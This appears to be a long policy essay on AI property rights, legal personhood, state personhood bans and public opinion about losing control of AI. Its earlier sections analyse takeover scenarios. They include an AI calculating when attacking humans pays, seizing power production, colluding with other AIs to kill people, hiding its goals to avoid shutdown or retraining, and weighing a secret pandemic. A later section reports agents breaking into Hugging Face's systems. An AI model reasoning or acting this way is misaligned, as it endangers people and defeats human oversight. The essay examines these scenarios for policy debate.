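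Even when trade is worth more than war, each side must trust the other not to attack. Suppose an AI system expects a total of V from trade and thinks humans will stay peaceful with probability p. Peace has an expected value of pV. Attacking yields 5,000 if humans stay peaceful and 1,000 if they attack too, so its expected value is 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). The system should choose peace only if p is greater than 1,000 ÷ (V − 4,000). The more trade is worth, the less certain the system must be that humans will stay peaceful. It must be 99.9% sure if V is 5,001, 50% sure if V is 6,000, and only 10% sure if V is 14,000.

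Salib and Goldstein recommend granting AI systems property and contract rights early, partly to signal peaceful intentions. While AI systems are still weak, humans could take everything they produce, so by sharing it humans would give up something they could have kept.

### A system that could take everything

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI system could benefit from hiring people even if they are worse than it at every task. They are responding to the concern that a much more powerful AI system might gain little from trading with humans. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 instead, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost work. Similarly, an AI system with too few chips might hire people to maintain its servers so that it can use the chips for something more valuable.

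This works only if humans don't use up the resource the AI system is short of. People can live without specialised chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that a system short of energy would do better to take over the world's power production and let humans starve.

They also argue that war is wasteful. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20% of all resources, each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gave them more. But if the AI system has a 95% chance of winning and war destroys only 5%, it can expect about 90% from fighting, and humans about 5%. It would then reject any settlement that gave it less than about 90%. Trade could still prevent a war, but it would leave humans with little control over resources.

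Salib and Goldstein cite two studies as evidence that trade reduces violence. One found that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In the other, an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Both studies are about people, who can't copy themselves and who need the same food and energy as their rivals. They make the effect of trade plausible but provide little evidence about how long it would work for machines.

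### Wealth as a danger

AI systems might use their earnings to become powerful enough to ignore humans, and the wealth-share arithmetic shows how a small holding could grow large. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make things worse if a moderately powerful system used its property to become so strong that it no longer feared war or needed trade. They still expect rights to reduce the danger overall, because they consider conflict with a moderately powerful system almost certain without rights.

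Granting AI systems rights looks sensible if the choice is between a war now and a possible war later. But if engineers could have kept a system under control or corrected its goals, granting it rights would have needlessly helped it become dangerous.

To limit the risk, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid an AI system from improving itself without human oversight or from spending money on weapons or political influence. It could also require the system to report how it uses its computing power. They would deny AI systems any general right to privacy or to copy themselves. They take no firm position on political rights, and note that foreign companies can usually enforce contracts without being able to vote.

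They also expect that people would revoke the rights if an AI system did something very frightening. Being able to revoke the rights makes it safer to grant them early, but it also weakens the assurance they are supposed to give. A system that knows humans may take away its property after an incident has reason to worry about incidents caused by other systems. But if humans can't revoke the rights, a mistake is much harder to correct.

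*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) similarly argues that a stable legal status might encourage advanced systems to cooperate. Like Alexander and Simon, it suggests that people could still shut a system down temporarily. That might be a reasonable compromise, but only if the system believes people will switch it on again.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes to protect AI systems further by giving each one ownership of its weights and the computing power it needs to exist, which nobody could take away. Its developer would lose the residual control right over the system. *Against Coercion* raises the obvious objection that the system might stop cooperating once it had these rights. Part of the answer is that AI systems would also want the law to protect them from each other. This gives them a good reason to keep some legal order, but they could set up one that excluded humans.

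### Barnett's case for freedom

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, draws on an earlier draft of Salib and Goldstein's article but puts more weight on deception. He expects the first misaligned AI agents to be too weak to take over the world but to want to avoid shutdown or retraining, so they will either try to escape or ask for legal freedoms. If people treat every such request as a sign of danger, he argues, the agents will learn to hide what they want.

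Barnett proposes that people consider letting capable AI agents own themselves, own property and make contracts. He gives the example of an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it can't own anything, it can pursue this goal only through deception or theft. If it can own a factory, it can make paperclips openly, and it would risk losing the factory if it committed crimes. He thinks people would lose little from the policy if AI systems turned out to share human goals, since the systems could give their income to people. He would also keep some technical controls.

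In a reply to the post, Steven Byrnes compares this to giving burglars money so they no longer need to break in. An AI system that wants to own property will look for ways around a ban on ownership. If people lift the ban, the same system may look for ways around laws against pollution, weapons or tax evasion. Byrnes argues that any legal limit will give some systems a reason to deceive people.

Barnett answers that humans also have different goals and mostly live in peace, because the law makes cooperation more profitable than crime. Byrnes thinks Barnett underestimates how strongly most people want to fit in, a desire that a machine may not share. Byrnes imagines an AI system that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. If it would lose everything when caught, it would still end up with 1.2 times its present wealth on average. The crime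 would be unprofitable only if the chance of getting caught were above 50%.

The burglar comparison is slightly unfair, since the paperclip maker would earn its factory and have something to lose. But the pandemic example shows that property can't replace detection and control. Byrnes raises a related, stronger objection that selfish AI systems might all gain by agreeing to kill humans and divide the humans' property. No individual contract between a human and a machine would prevent this.

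### An entity that victims can sue

Property would also give courts something to take from an AI system that did damage. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI system without rights has nothing to lose, so the threat of a fine can't influence it. If it could own things and trade, a court could fine it or bar it from certain kinds of business, just as a lawyer can lose a licence. The court could also fit the penalty to the offence, whereas an owner who can only delete the system can't punish it mildly. Milei's claim that governments could fine and dissolve AI-run companies depends on the same idea.

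One proposal would sometimes set the fine for a violation according to how much it helped an AI system escape human control, rather than how much harm it caused. An AI system that secretly improved itself might hurt nobody at first, so a fine equal to the damage would be zero. The proposal is sensible in principle, but a court would have to estimate the value of power that the system had not yet used.

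The main difficulty for victims is that a defendant can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer expects to earn $10 million from an AI system that has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $20 million, so a developer who had to pay for the damage would not release the system. Now suppose the AI system is legally a separate person, it alone is liable, and the developer has given it $5 million. The developer's expected loss is only $100,000, so it releases the system. If the accident happens, the victims recover 0.5% of their losses.

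A strong objection is that legal personality would let developers shed responsibility, as in Brakel's example of a firm that sets up an AI entity to take its risks. People could avoid taxes in a similar way. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who asks why anyone would own an AI system and pay taxes when they could program it, "renounce ownership, and enjoy its services tax-free".

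A legislature could deal with this by keeping the developer liable as well, or by requiring the AI system to carry enough insurance. The AI system's property would then add to what victims can recover instead of replacing the developer's money. But if a solvent developer or insurer has to pay anyway, legal personality is little more than the formality Chesterman describes.

The liability argument is therefore most convincing when there is no human left to hold responsible. Salib and Goldstein support new laws that hold people accountable for AI systems, but expect such laws to fail once the systems can operate without human oversight. The laws could fail in this way for a system that had escaped or outlived its developer. Liability is a poor reason to give legal personality to a system like Luna, whose owner is easy to find.

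### Who owns what an autonomous system earns?

Businesses also need to know who owns an asset before they buy from it, lend to it or invest in it. Fagan, a law professor, gives the example of a newsletter that software writes, sends out and charges for without human help. If someone lost the record of who owned it, the software could keep collecting subscriptions and paying for its server, but nobody would pay tax on the profit.

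An ownerless system that paid no tax could undercut its competitors. If two programs offered the same tax-filing service and only one paid tax, customers would gradually move to the other, which could charge less. Autonomous agents can also create more agents without human instructions. Cowen suggests nobody owns these new agents, and thinks leaving their income untaxed would be a bad idea.

One solution would be to let the software own its earnings and tax it directly. Fagan instead treats AI systems as property and uses old rules to decide who owns them. If someone can trace a system to its originator, the originator should own it under the doctrine of accession, by which the owner of a cow also owns its calves. This preserves the incentive to invest and leaves somebody accountable.

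If nobody can trace a system, Fagan would usually give it to the first person who takes control of it. This would normally be the server's owner if the software is on a private server, or the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody if it is on a large cloud service. Capturing a system would sometimes cost more than the system was worth, so Fagan proposes that governments or charities offer bounties. For example, if a program worth $2,000 cost $5,000 to capture, the bounty would have to be more than $3,000 to make the capture worthwhile.

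These rules weaken the argument that AI systems must own property for ownership to be clear. Assigning everything to a human makes ownership just as clear, and tax authorities already know how to deal with people and companies. But the rule for cloud software may reward people for breaking into that software, and a sufficiently capable system might resist capture, leaving its legal owner without control over it.

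### Does a machine need a wage?

A system that earns money may also work harder or invest more carefully. In Hart and Moore's example, the chef learns a new cuisine only if the yacht's ownership lets them keep enough of the gain. An AI system might likewise put more effort into a long project if it could keep part of the result.

But the chef already wants money before anyone offers the job, whereas developers train an AI system to want certain things. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats property rights as one way to determine an agent's rewards. Economists sometimes recommend selling a firm to the person who runs it, so that this person cares about the whole profit. The equivalent for a robot is to build in the true human goals. If developers could do this, the robot would do its best without owning anything.

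The argument that rights would give AI systems an incentive to work applies mainly to systems whose training has partly failed. A system with goals of its own might hold back effort that its owner can't measure, and an offer of extra computing power might persuade it to do more. The owner could make that offer without any change in the law, as some slave owners did when they let slaves keep earnings. Legal rights would matter if the system didn't trust the owner to deliver the reward, since it could then rely on an enforceable contract. But a company that dealt with many AI systems might also keep its word to protect its reputation.

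Salib and Goldstein mention another economic benefit, which is that even perfectly well-meaning AI systems could use prices to decide where scarce resources do the most good. This requires budgets and permission to trade. Luna has had both at Andon Market without owning any of the goods it sells.

### Would people actually grant these rights?

Salib and Goldstein argue that people should grant these rights, but they reject the view that societies will recognise AI systems' property rights simply because trade is so valuable. Judges are unlikely to ignore a statute that makes AI systems property, even if they see the benefits of changing it. Companies are unlikely to give their old models bank accounts unless the law requires it.

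AI companies' incentives are a large part of the problem. A company that switches off a misaligned system gets the whole benefit of replacing it, while everyone shares the risk that the system resists. If the law let the system own what it earns, the public would be safer, but the company would lose income from a model it had paid to train. The companies with the most influence over AI law would therefore bear much of the cost of these rights.

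Voters may not support these rights either. Barnett expects granting rights to misaligned systems to be very unpopular, at least at first. Salib and Goldstein think appealing to human safety would work better than appealing to AI suffering, and point out how little people will pay to prevent cruelty to farm animals. But voters would have to give up some control immediately in return for protection from a danger that many of them would rather address by being able to switch the systems off.

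A company could profit if the law let an AI entity bear liability for the company's accidents, so it has a reason to lobby for such a law even if the public would be worse off. It also has a reason to let AI systems manage money and sign contracts on its behalf, because it keeps the profit. Neither reason would lead it to support AI systems that own themselves. Economic pressure is therefore more likely to produce AI-run companies with human shareholders than the independent AI traders Salib and Goldstein have in mind. That would change if AI systems did noticeably better work for firms that let them keep part of their earnings, because competitors would then have to make the same offer.

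## What does the law now forbid AI systems to own or run?

No American state lets an AI system own property or sue in its own name, and none did before legislators took up AI personhood. Four states have passed personhood bans since 2022. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), the bans have little immediate effect and mainly stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons. Without the bans, a judge could have tried to do so, because American judges make a good deal of law through their decisions.

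These laws deal with AI systems owning things for themselves. A law can forbid that and still let AI systems run companies that people own.

### Four state laws

Idaho passed the first ban in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The statute, which Justia's *Section 5-346* (2023) reproduces, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". It doesn't define any of these terms.

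Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces how the text was drafted. The first draft denied personhood to "animals", which includes human beings, and did not protect companies, which are arguably inanimate objects. Within a week the sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, brought a second draft that added "nonhuman" and preserved the status of companies and municipalities that Idaho law recognised before July 2022.

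Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list of eleven categories, including weather and astronomical objects. Its law bars every governmental entity, including the courts and the legislature, from granting or recognising legal personhood in anything on the list. The law defines personhood to include the rights and duties of companies as well as those of human beings, so a Utah judge couldn't avoid the ban by treating an AI system as a corporation. A later legislature could repeal the law by an ordinary vote.

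As passed, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) excludes environmental elements, AI, animals and inanimate objects from the state code's general definition of "person". An early version would also have barred personhood for corporations and government bodies, although a separate clause protected existing ones. A Senate committee replaced that version with one sentence in the definition.

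Tennessee used the same method in April 2026. Its definition of "person" now excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's record, *HB 849*. As introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849* expressly kept corporations, firms and companies as persons.

| State | Year | Method | House vote | Senate vote |
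|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Forbids granting personhood | 50–17 | 30–5 |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Changes the definition of "person" | 85–5 | 47–0 |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids granting or recognising personhood | 58–11 | 19–6 |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Changes the definition of "person" | 93–2 | 26–6 |

Defining "person" to exclude AI is weaker than prohibiting AI personhood, because a definition only affects how judges read the word in other statutes. North Dakota's definition does not apply where the context requires another meaning, according to the copy of the code at Counsel Stack. Liebman therefore counts only Idaho and Utah as having banned AI personhood, and by the same reasoning Tennessee would not count.

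### How many states?

Other counts are higher because they include bills that have not become law. AI Frontiers counted twelve states with bills introduced since 2022, including four with laws in force. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted laws against recognizing AI consciousness, personhood or moral status, and still lists Tennessee's bill as pending.

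Oklahoma has come closest to becoming the fifth state with a ban. Its House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Oklahoma was not among the four states with laws in force in AI Frontiers' count of 1 September. The count also did not include Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina or Washington, where The Regulatory Review lists bills as pending. Earlier in the year, Wisconsin legislators considered a ban that would also have stopped AI systems from marrying.

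Legislators have copied much of this from each other. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri repeat Utah's eleven categories and its definitions. Washington's bill would rule out personhood for AI systems, but it arose from a dispute over a river. It came three months after voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River, and its sponsor described it as a response to an anti-development agenda.

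None of these laws and bills has an expiry date. The Regulatory Review proposes that such laws expire after ten years, or be reviewed automatically if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Without either provision, a ban stays until a majority wants to remove it. AI systems can't vote or lobby for removal, though companies that would profit from AI personhood can lobby for it.

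### Ohio's House Bill 469

Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, goes much further than the four laws. The bill declares AI systems "nonsentient", denies them any form of legal personhood, and then addresses particular rights in turn.

Under the Ohio bill, an AI system could not own, control or hold title to anything, including land, intellectual property, bank accounts and digital assets. Whatever it earns or manages would belong to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". If Andon Market were in Ohio, its candles would presumably belong to Andon Labs, which deployed Luna. But Anthropic developed the underlying model, and the bill has no rule for choosing between a developer and a deployer. They might sue each other over more valuable property, such as an invention.

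**Company leadership.** The bill would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, or in a similar role, and any such appointment would be void. Luna could not be the shop's manager. However, the provision regulates formal control much more than actual control, because a human manager could still take Luna's advice on every order and dismissal as long as the owner maintained "proper oversight".

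**Marriage.** A marriage between a person and an AI system, or between two AI systems, would have no legal effect. The provision attracted jokes, and Claggett told Fox News that he wasn't expecting robot weddings soon. He wanted to keep AI systems from acquiring a spouse's powers, such as making financial and medical decisions for someone else.

**Liability.** Under H.B. 469, the owner or user who directed an AI system would be liable for any harm it caused. The developer or manufacturer could be liable for a defect, but the system could never be liable. Calling a system "aligned" would not excuse anyone. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for the legislature's research office, notes that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term. The definition covers behaviour that nobody programmed, for which fault is hardest to assign.

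The liability rules would prevent a developer from leaving an underfunded AI entity solely liable for an accident, but the developer could try the same thing with an ordinary subsidiary. Victims could then hold the parent company liable only if they proved that someone had deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to evade responsibility, that the corporate structure served to hide or deflect liability, or that the parent had directly controlled the AI system while shielding itself behind layers of companies. This is better for victims than if the AI were a separate legal person, but they would have to win an argument about intentions or corporate structure before collecting anything.

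Missouri's version, which the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* summarises, has nearly the same provisions on property, office and marriage.

### Is fear of losing control the motive?

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* surveys these "Exclusion Bills" and names religious belief, human accountability and child safety as their main motives. It finds that the bills of 2022 to 2024 were largely a reaction against legal rights for nature.

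The record from Idaho fits this finding. Nichols told a Senate committee that the farm industry had brought the issue to her because it feared that personhood for animals would interfere with its business. *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*, in East Idaho News, described the aim as preventing new protections for animals and natural resources. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, an advocacy group, supported the bill as a defence of the right "to own and control animals, natural resources and technology". These supporters cared about control, but they were worried that environmentalists would take it from landowners.

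Nichols told colleagues that workers at a planned robot brothel in Texas were about to get labour rights, one of several stories that Liebman considers misleading. She later explained her reasons in an email to the law professor Sital Kalantry, whose *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (2025) quotes her as saying that natural rights come from the Creator and that AI personhood would put machines on the same footing as humans or corporations in courts and contracts.

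In written testimony in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023), one resident warned that computers might want human rights once they knew they were smarter than people, and asked for a law to prevent it. An electrical engineer worried that whoever built a harmful system would escape the consequences because there would be no person or bank account to sue. Others wrote that rights come from God. The bill's sponsor, Cole Christensen, cited an article on giving nature legal rights and another on recognising AI as an inventor. According to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*, he also blamed the World Economic Forum, which he accused of wanting to phase out legislatures.

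The later bills focus on AI, and control is more prominent in them. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions AI chief executives and chatbots that ran for office, alongside teenage suicides and the difference between machines and "God-created life". Claggett wants a human to be liable for any misconduct, however sophisticated AI becomes. Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, compared AI to a hammer in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He has also said companies should not be able to shift blame for accidents onto AI.

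Legislators can therefore pass a personhood ban even if they have little fear of a machine takeover. Their motives still affect what the ban covers and what might later persuade people to drop it. Someone who wants a defendant who can pay damages might accept an AI company that carried enough insurance. Someone who believes that only humans bear God's image probably wouldn't accept an AI person on any terms, but has no particular reason to object when an AI system runs a company that humans own.

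Legislators also risked almost nothing by voting for these bans. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports virtually no organised opposition, and North Dakota's chamber of commerce testified as neutral. The one notable court challenge, to Utah's law, came from an animal-rights group, and a judge dismissed it in May 2025 without ruling on its merits. A vote of 94 to 2 shows that a ban is popular when no employer opposes it, but it is poor evidence of how the same legislators would vote if one did.

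### Inventors, authors and electronic persons

Federal courts have refused AI systems the narrower status of inventor or author. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents with his AI system DABUS as the inventor, and for copyright in a picture with another of his systems as the author. He lost the patent case, *Thaler v. Vidal*, in 2022 because the Patent Act describes an inventor as an "individual", which the judges took to mean a human being. An appeals court ruled against him in the copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in 2025, holding that a machine is not an "author" under the Copyright Act.

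Thaler wanted the rights for himself, as the machine's owner, so the courts didn't have to decide whether an AI system could ever hold property. Congress could also change either statute. Under the current rule, if an AI system designs a drug and no human contributes enough to count as an inventor, the company can't patent the design, so it has a reason to put a chemist's name on the application. An examiner would find it hard to discover how little the chemist had done. The rule could stay in force for decades while many of the named inventors did less and less of the inventing.

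In 2017 the European Parliament suggested creating a legal status of "electronic persons" for robots. More than 150 experts in law, robotics and AI signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the European Commission never proposed it. In October 2020 the Parliament resolved that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on those who develop, supply and use AI systems. The EU dropped the idea of electronic persons but did not ban it, so a future Parliament would not have to repeal a prohibition to revive it.

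### A company with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern's argument avoids the question of AI personality by using a legal person that already exists, the limited liability company. This type of business protects its owners, called members, from its debts and lets them write most of its internal rules. His route has four steps:

1. A person founds a limited liability company and is its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the contract that contains the internal rules. Under it, the company must do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
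3. The founder resigns, and nobody replaces them.
4. The company continues to exist, with its property and its bank balance, and the agreement still ties its actions to the software.

In Chesterman's shorter version, the founder makes the software a member before leaving. A personhood ban would block this wherever company law requires members to be persons. It wouldn't obviously block the version with no members, because the company, rather than the software, holds all the rights. A corporation would be harder to use, since Delaware, for example, requires directors to be natural persons.

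The main legal objection is that such a company may not last. Under the model statute that many states have followed, a limited liability company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replies that the operating agreement can override this rule, because it isn't one of the rules the statute protects from change. A judge could answer that an operating agreement is a contract between members and has no force once they have all left. Bayern's fallback is two companies, each the only member of the other, so that both always have a member, though a judge who objected to a company with no members would probably object to this too.

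A memberless company run by AI would also face practical obstacles, since banks must identify their customers and states can dissolve companies that stop filing reports. Capable software could hire people to handle the paperwork, but a court might then see those people as the ones in charge. For now the memberless company is an argument in law journals, and a business that wanted AI management could get nearly all the benefit while keeping a human owner.

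### What each law leaves open

The laws differ considerably in how they treat the five steps from tool to owner. "Not addressed" in the table means the answer depends on other law, such as the rules on companies without members.

| Law | Tool | Agent with delegated authority | AI-run company, human responsible | AI-run company, no human responsible | Owner in its own name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
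| Idaho and Utah | Open | Open | Open | Not addressed | Closed |
| North Dakota and Tennessee | Open | Open | Open | Not addressed | Closed where a statute says "person" |
| Ohio's bill | Open | Open | Open if humans hold the offices | Mostly closed | Closed |
| Delaware corporation law | Open | Open | Open under a human board | Closed | Not addressed |
| *Thaler* rulings | Open | Open | Open | Not addressed | Closed for a machine as inventor or author |
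| European Union | Open | Open | Open | Not addressed | No such status, but no ban |

Ohio's bill mostly blocks the fourth step, but its definition of a "person" includes companies, so the person responsible for an AI system could be a company with no people in it. Bayern's operating agreement also doesn't appoint the software to any office, although a court might well decide that the software was doing a manager's job.

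North Dakota's gap is wider because its code counts any "organization" as a person, including foreign companies. On its face, that definition would cover the companies without humans that Argentina's bill would allow. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who sees a similar conflict in Idaho between the ban on AI personhood and the personhood of companies that AI systems operate. Halsey would resolve it by repealing the ban. A legislature could instead require every company to have a human who is accountable for it.

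### A registered company for AI agents

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new type of company with such a requirement. They begin with a hypothetical household in 2030 that asks an AI agent to improve its internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one decided to use that connection.

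Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. To be legally valid, each action would need a digital certificate identifying the company. The human owner would give this certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. If an agent signed a harmful contract, the victim could trace it to the company and then to a human owner.

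They also expect the A-corp to make AI systems themselves respond to the law. Agents need computing power to pursue their goals, and the company would own it. A manager that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals would risk losing this computing power, so it would have reason to choose agents carefully and avoid fines. Badly managed companies would run out of money and disappear.

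This depends on agents having no easier way to get computing power. A fine on the company would do less to deter an agent that could steal computing power or borrow it from a careless user. Human ownership could also become a formality if people rented out their names as owners and never checked what the company did. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough businesses to adopt the form voluntarily, and they discuss making it compulsory. Businesses would then have to pay to register and certify their agents, which would give them a reason to operate somewhere without the rule.

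The A-corp would belong on the third step of the ladder, because a human would own it. The four existing bans probably wouldn't prevent a state from creating it, since the company, not the AI, would be the legal person. But Ohio's bill would void the appointment of its AI manager. A state that passed the bill to keep humans accountable would therefore also rule out a company designed to make AI agents' actions traceable to a human.

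## Does public fear of losing control change what governments do?

Most Americans want people to stay in control of AI, but by December 2026 governments had made few binding rules to ensure this. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Two months later, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and the main federal response was a voluntary agreement with six companies.

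About as many people in the same poll wanted the government to protect workers. A politician responding to public worry about AI can therefore choose among several concerns, and a law about jobs or data centres does little to settle who controls AI systems.

### Separating the fears

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *Terminator*, a film in which robots kill people. If a poll asked him about losing jobs to AI and about losing control of it, he would probably say he was worried about both.

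Three polls allow a rough comparison of the two fears: the October poll, a Reuters/Ipsos survey of over 4,400 adults reported in Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*, and an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos survey reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Poll | Losing control | Losing jobs |
|---|---|---|
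| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 67% said AI will have consequences beyond our control | 71% worried that many people will lose work permanently |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | About 80% called keeping AI under human control highly important | About 80% said the same of protecting workers |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI | 65% saw a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs |

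Fear of economic disruption and fear of AI falling out of human control are about equally common. But when voters had to choose between them in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, they leaned towards economic disruption. Fear for jobs is also growing. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier.

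"Losing control" also covers more than one danger. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, while about twice as many feared that people would become unable to decide without AI. That dependence could grow even if machines never owned anything. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports on a September survey of 2,051 adults by CBS News and YouGov. Most people worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, but even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Banning AI systems from owning property would do little about that second worry, because a criminal can use an AI system that owns nothing.

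People also worry about children and privacy. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher who regularly uses AI to prepare lessons, told the Associated Press that the government had to protect both. She complained that the president lets companies do whatever they want. A law on chatbots for teenagers might satisfy her without restricting AI-run companies.

### What people think of AI rights

Fewer surveys cover rights. The Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies attitudes to digital minds, has surveyed Americans about sentient AI since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes Compared to a Nationally Representative* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI in the institute's survey of 1,099 adults in November and December 2024. The figure was 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. These figures include people who only "somewhat" agreed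 and exclude those with no opinion, so they overstate how many people feel strongly.

The same project's earlier data also show some sympathy for machines. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI and 71% agreed that such systems would deserve respect. In the June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, only 11% supported eventual rights or personhood. The questions differ in that the Sentience Institute asks people to suppose the machine is sentient, so opposition to AI rights might soften if more people came to believe that machines have feelings. In the 2024 survey, 17% thought sentient AI already existed and 38% weren't sure.

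Familiarity might also weaken the opposition, though the evidence conflicts. Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. This group had much more experience with AI, and only 57% supported the ban. But differences in experience and background didn't reliably explain the gap between the samples. Gallup found that Americans had become more negative about AI even as they had become more familiar with it. The share who said it does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026.

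Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* comes closest to measuring opinion on rights of control. About 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans and parole. Respondents clearly want humans to keep formal control, but a manager who approved every AI recommendation would satisfy both that preference and Ohio's bill.

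### How much the issue matters to voters

Voters say they want the government to regulate AI. In May, 40% of registered voters called AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37% called it very urgent, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). In a survey of 1,330 citizens by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

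It is less clear how many of them vote on it. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation) reports that 56% of voters in November's exit polls called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. That question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for other reasons. Days before the election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) concluded from the polls that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Both findings can be true, because someone who agrees that AI matters may still care more about prices or the president.

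Data centres had the clearest effect on local politics. In a March poll of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed building one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). People can oppose a data centre for these reasons without fearing that humans will lose control of AI.

### From a break-in to a voluntary accord

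In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two polls give no sign that the incident caused a surge in the share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast. It was 64% in the October AP-NORC poll. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63% in February, five months before the break-in, based on the survey of 5,119 adults behind Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The comparison isn't exact, since 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure.

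The incident had a more visible effect on people inside the industry. Employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay warning that AI systems were starting to improve themselves. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate internationally. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 23 September the two men briefed the United Nations Security Council.

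The letters, briefings and voluntary evaluations were not legally binding, and a company that let evaluators in could later ask them to leave. But these steps made it respectable for politicians to worry about losing control of AI, because the warning now came from the people who build the systems.

President Donald Trump rejected slowing AI development, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and has called warnings about AI a "hoax", The Pulse of NH reports. In late September his government nevertheless agreed with China to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. An incident channel makes sense only if both governments think AI could go dangerously wrong. But the agreement only obliges them to talk and does not limit what either can build.

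On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and an executive order accompanied it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

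The accord addresses loss of control. After officials met the companies on 3 December, the White House said that the internal controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is a fair description of what happened to Hugging Face. The companies also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Missing these dates would break a promise to the president but would not be illegal. Fear of losing control influenced what the accord covers but did not make it enforceable.

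### State laws and the federal attack on them

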